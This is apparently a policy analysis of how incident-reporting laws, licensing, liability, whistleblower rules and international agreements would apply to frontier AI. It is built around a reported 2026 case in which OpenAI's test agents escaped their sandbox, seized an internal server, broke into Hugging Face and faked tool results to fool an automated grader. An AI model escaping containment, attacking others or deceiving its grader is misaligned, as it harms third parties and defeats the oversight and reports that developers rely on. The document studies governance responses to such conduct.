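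New York's RAISE Act has the same four-part definition, according to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and that period also begins when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

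### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

Critics blamed the reporting thresholds. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that lawmakers had "made the bar so high" that companies would report only the most grievous incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services agreed that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

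The critics were right about the outcome, but the usual explanation is too simple because the figures of 50 people and $1 billion apply directly to only one of the four categories. For two others, which cover stolen weights and loss of control, a single resulting injury is enough. The break-in fell outside these three categories because nobody was hurt and the damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion.

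Deception is the category that might have applied, since it requires no injury. SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The better argument against reporting is that the agents mostly broke through OpenAI's controls without deceiving anyone. They did fake some tool results, but mainly to fool an automated grader. A lawyer could argue that faking these results was enough to count as deception, and that agents that can break out and attack a company demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's reading is defensible, but the law's wording doesn't settle the question.

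The RAISE Act could not have applied in any case, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bores's claim about the earlier version is plausible, because its New York State Senate text required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and its list of incidents began with a model acting autonomously.

A more serious gap concerns theft. If a spy agency copied the weights of the most dangerous model in California, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was injured, by which time the warning would be of little use. Lawmakers seem to have intended this, since a California Assembly analysis says amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

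In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the best available warning, the takeover of OpenAI's own server in late June.

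### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

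A code of practice, published in July 2025, tells companies how they can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. The deadline for a first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying out its own weights, even if nobody is injured. Stix and colleagues note that the code also treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and that its definition doesn't necessarily imply the loss is irreversible, so a reversible escape could qualify.

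European law is weaker on internal use. Its duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under the code, signatories should assess risk throughout a model's life, but a model its developer never means to sell may fall outside the Act. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. SB 53 is more direct, requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

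### Would faster reports have helped?

Members of Congress have proposed wider rules. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set a 72-hour reporting deadline. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts four kinds of reportable incident, three of which would be reportable even if no harm occurred.

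On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. The table generously assumes that each rule covered this discovery and that the time limits started that day.

| Rule | Status | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | 8 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours | 8 July |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | In use | 5 days | 10 July |
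| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days | 12 July |
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 20 July |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and lost their access on 13 July. A report under SB 53 could have arrived a week after that. Even a 72-hour report would not have reached officials until 8 July, and someone would then have had to read it, understand it and call OpenAI. To prevent the break-in, the rule would also have had to keep the test closed until someone outside the team had reviewed the repairs.

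Reporting also depends on the company noticing the incident, because deadlines start only at discovery. OpenAI did not know for 12 days that its agents were loose on the internet. It told the public within a day of finding out, so a legal duty to report would not have made it disclose the attack any sooner. The duty matters more for companies that would rather say nothing. KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have gone rogue at companies that kept quiet.

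Incident reports help less when a company knowingly deploys a dangerous system, because the company may see no incident to report. Boeing recorded its ten-second test before any plane had crashed. A reporting rule would have to cover dangerous test results as well as accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm.

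### Outside inspection

An inspector can find problems that a company has missed or has chosen not to report. The prospect of an inspection also gives managers a reason to fix problems beforehand. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. The state's SB 53 requires neither, although a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors. New York's final law also omits audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

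Without such a duty, the company decides what the inspectors see. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators at OpenAI could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation of the attack. Unlike investigators whom a company invites in, a prosecutor can usually demand records.

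The FRONTIER Act would create an official in the Commerce Department to license the independent organisations that check developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether these organisations remained independent of the companies they inspected. This is a sensible precaution, given Boeing's influence over the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA.

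Inspection works on both routes if inspectors can see internal tests and security as well as finished products. But an inspector who can only write a report has little power over a company that has already decided to accept the risk.

### Licensing before release

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before deploying a system. Like any government veto, it eases the developer's fear of falling behind, because domestic rivals face the same review. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would put the Department of Energy in charge of approvals and of estimating the likelihood of loss of control. According to Stix and colleagues, the bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that breaks its operators' rules or works beyond its intended scope,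 so the July escape would have counted.

Requiring a licence to release a system cannot contain one that escapes before its developer applies. The requirement might also increase the number of dangerous tests, because a licensing office would want the kind of evidence OpenAI was seeking when it ran ExploitGym to find out what safeguards its models needed. The licence should therefore come with containment rules for the tests that applicants have to run.

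Licensing can also fail to keep dangerous systems out of use. The 737 MAX had a government certificate, and the FAA did not withdraw it after the first crash. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told lawmakers that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and wanted them to add reports of harm that emerges later. A licensing law also covers only what it defines as deployment. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation. A licensing law that copied this definition would let companies use their strongest models internally without permission.

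When the government is the customer, it has less reason to refuse. State law is little help here, because SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Some bills would instead let officials stop a model in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use when a catastrophic risk is imminent. According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security and require large companies to build ways to shut down or slow their models, according to Politico (2026). Officials could use these powers to stop an escaped agent still running on its developer's servers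 or a product that a company refuses to withdraw, but not stolen or published weights on somebody else's computer. They would also need to know that something is wrong before they could act.

None of this was law by the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation, although his administration had forced a model off the market in June. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

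### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, so it has to weigh their losses alongside its own profits. Courts enforce liability when victims sue, which means no regulator has to predict the danger. It can act on both routes, since a company might owe damages for selling a dangerous model or for guarding one carelessly.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is at most $1 billion, a hundredth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers would charge careless companies more, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either.

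Causation is also hard to prove. If thieves steal a model, alter it and attack a hospital, the developer will blame the thieves. The RAISE Act expressly leaves companies free to argue that somebody else was responsible, and it gives victims no right to sue under it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California dropped liability provisions after industry lobbying. Victims in both states can still sue for ordinary negligence, but they would need evidence of what the developer knew, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

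### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside does. Whistleblower protection reduces what they lose by reporting it, and managers who expect a report may be less willing to overrule a warning. Protection is most useful when executives are deliberately deploying a dangerous system and hiding what they know.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

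But the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming may not qualify, though one on a safety team would. Contractors also seem to be excluded. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general law if they report a legal violation, but a dangerous release may be legal. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection.

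Whistleblower protection does much less to prevent escapes and thefts, because often nobody knows enough to report anything. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June needed a better rule about when to stop it, which a safe way to complain to the attorney general would not have provided.

### International agreement

A national law can weaken the race between companies in one country, but not the race between countries. A treaty could change governments' incentives too, if each could see that the others were complying. No court or police force has authority over them, so each government would have to enforce the treaty by threatening to stop complying if the others do.

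The United States and China are a long way from that. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

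The incident channel is the most practical of these steps, and it mainly helps with involuntary deployment. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation through the channel could stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. But the channel gives neither country a reason to hold back a dangerous model. That would require agreed limits and a way to check them, including on models that companies use only internally, and neither country has published anything like this.

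### Cost, secrecy and the advantage of large companies

The tools that help most on both routes are reports of near misses, inspections that cover internal use, and an emergency power to halt a model. They are also the most likely to require companies to give the government sensitive information.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason to keep technical specifications out of a statute, but a poor reason to oppose a duty to report stolen weights, since that duty would mean the same thing whatever the next model can do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, similarly defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but says California will need stronger outside assessment and fuller reports of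 serious incidents.

Different rules in each state add to the cost. Illinois has now joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules by creating one national standard. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. If Congress later weakened the national rules, states could not fill the gap.

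Secrecy is harder to judge. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records law, and the public will get only an annual summary, starting in 2027, that combines incidents and names no companies. Publishing a description of how agents escaped could help the next attacker, and a company may be franker if its rivals won't read its report. US aviation has a confidential reporting system to encourage the same frankness, and NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. But Hugging Face would have needed to know quickly that somebody's agents were loose, so a confidential report is inadequate unless officials must warn the people at risk. A government office that collects unpatched weaknesses from every leading laboratory would also be a tempting target, as the NSA was.

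Compliance costs small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. SB 53 reduces the problem by requiring frameworks and internal-use summaries only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company that trains a frontier model can lose it to thieves as easily as a large one. It must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish how it protects its weights. A fairer rule would scale the duties to what the model can do and help small developers pay for security, although the largest companies would still find it easiest to comply.
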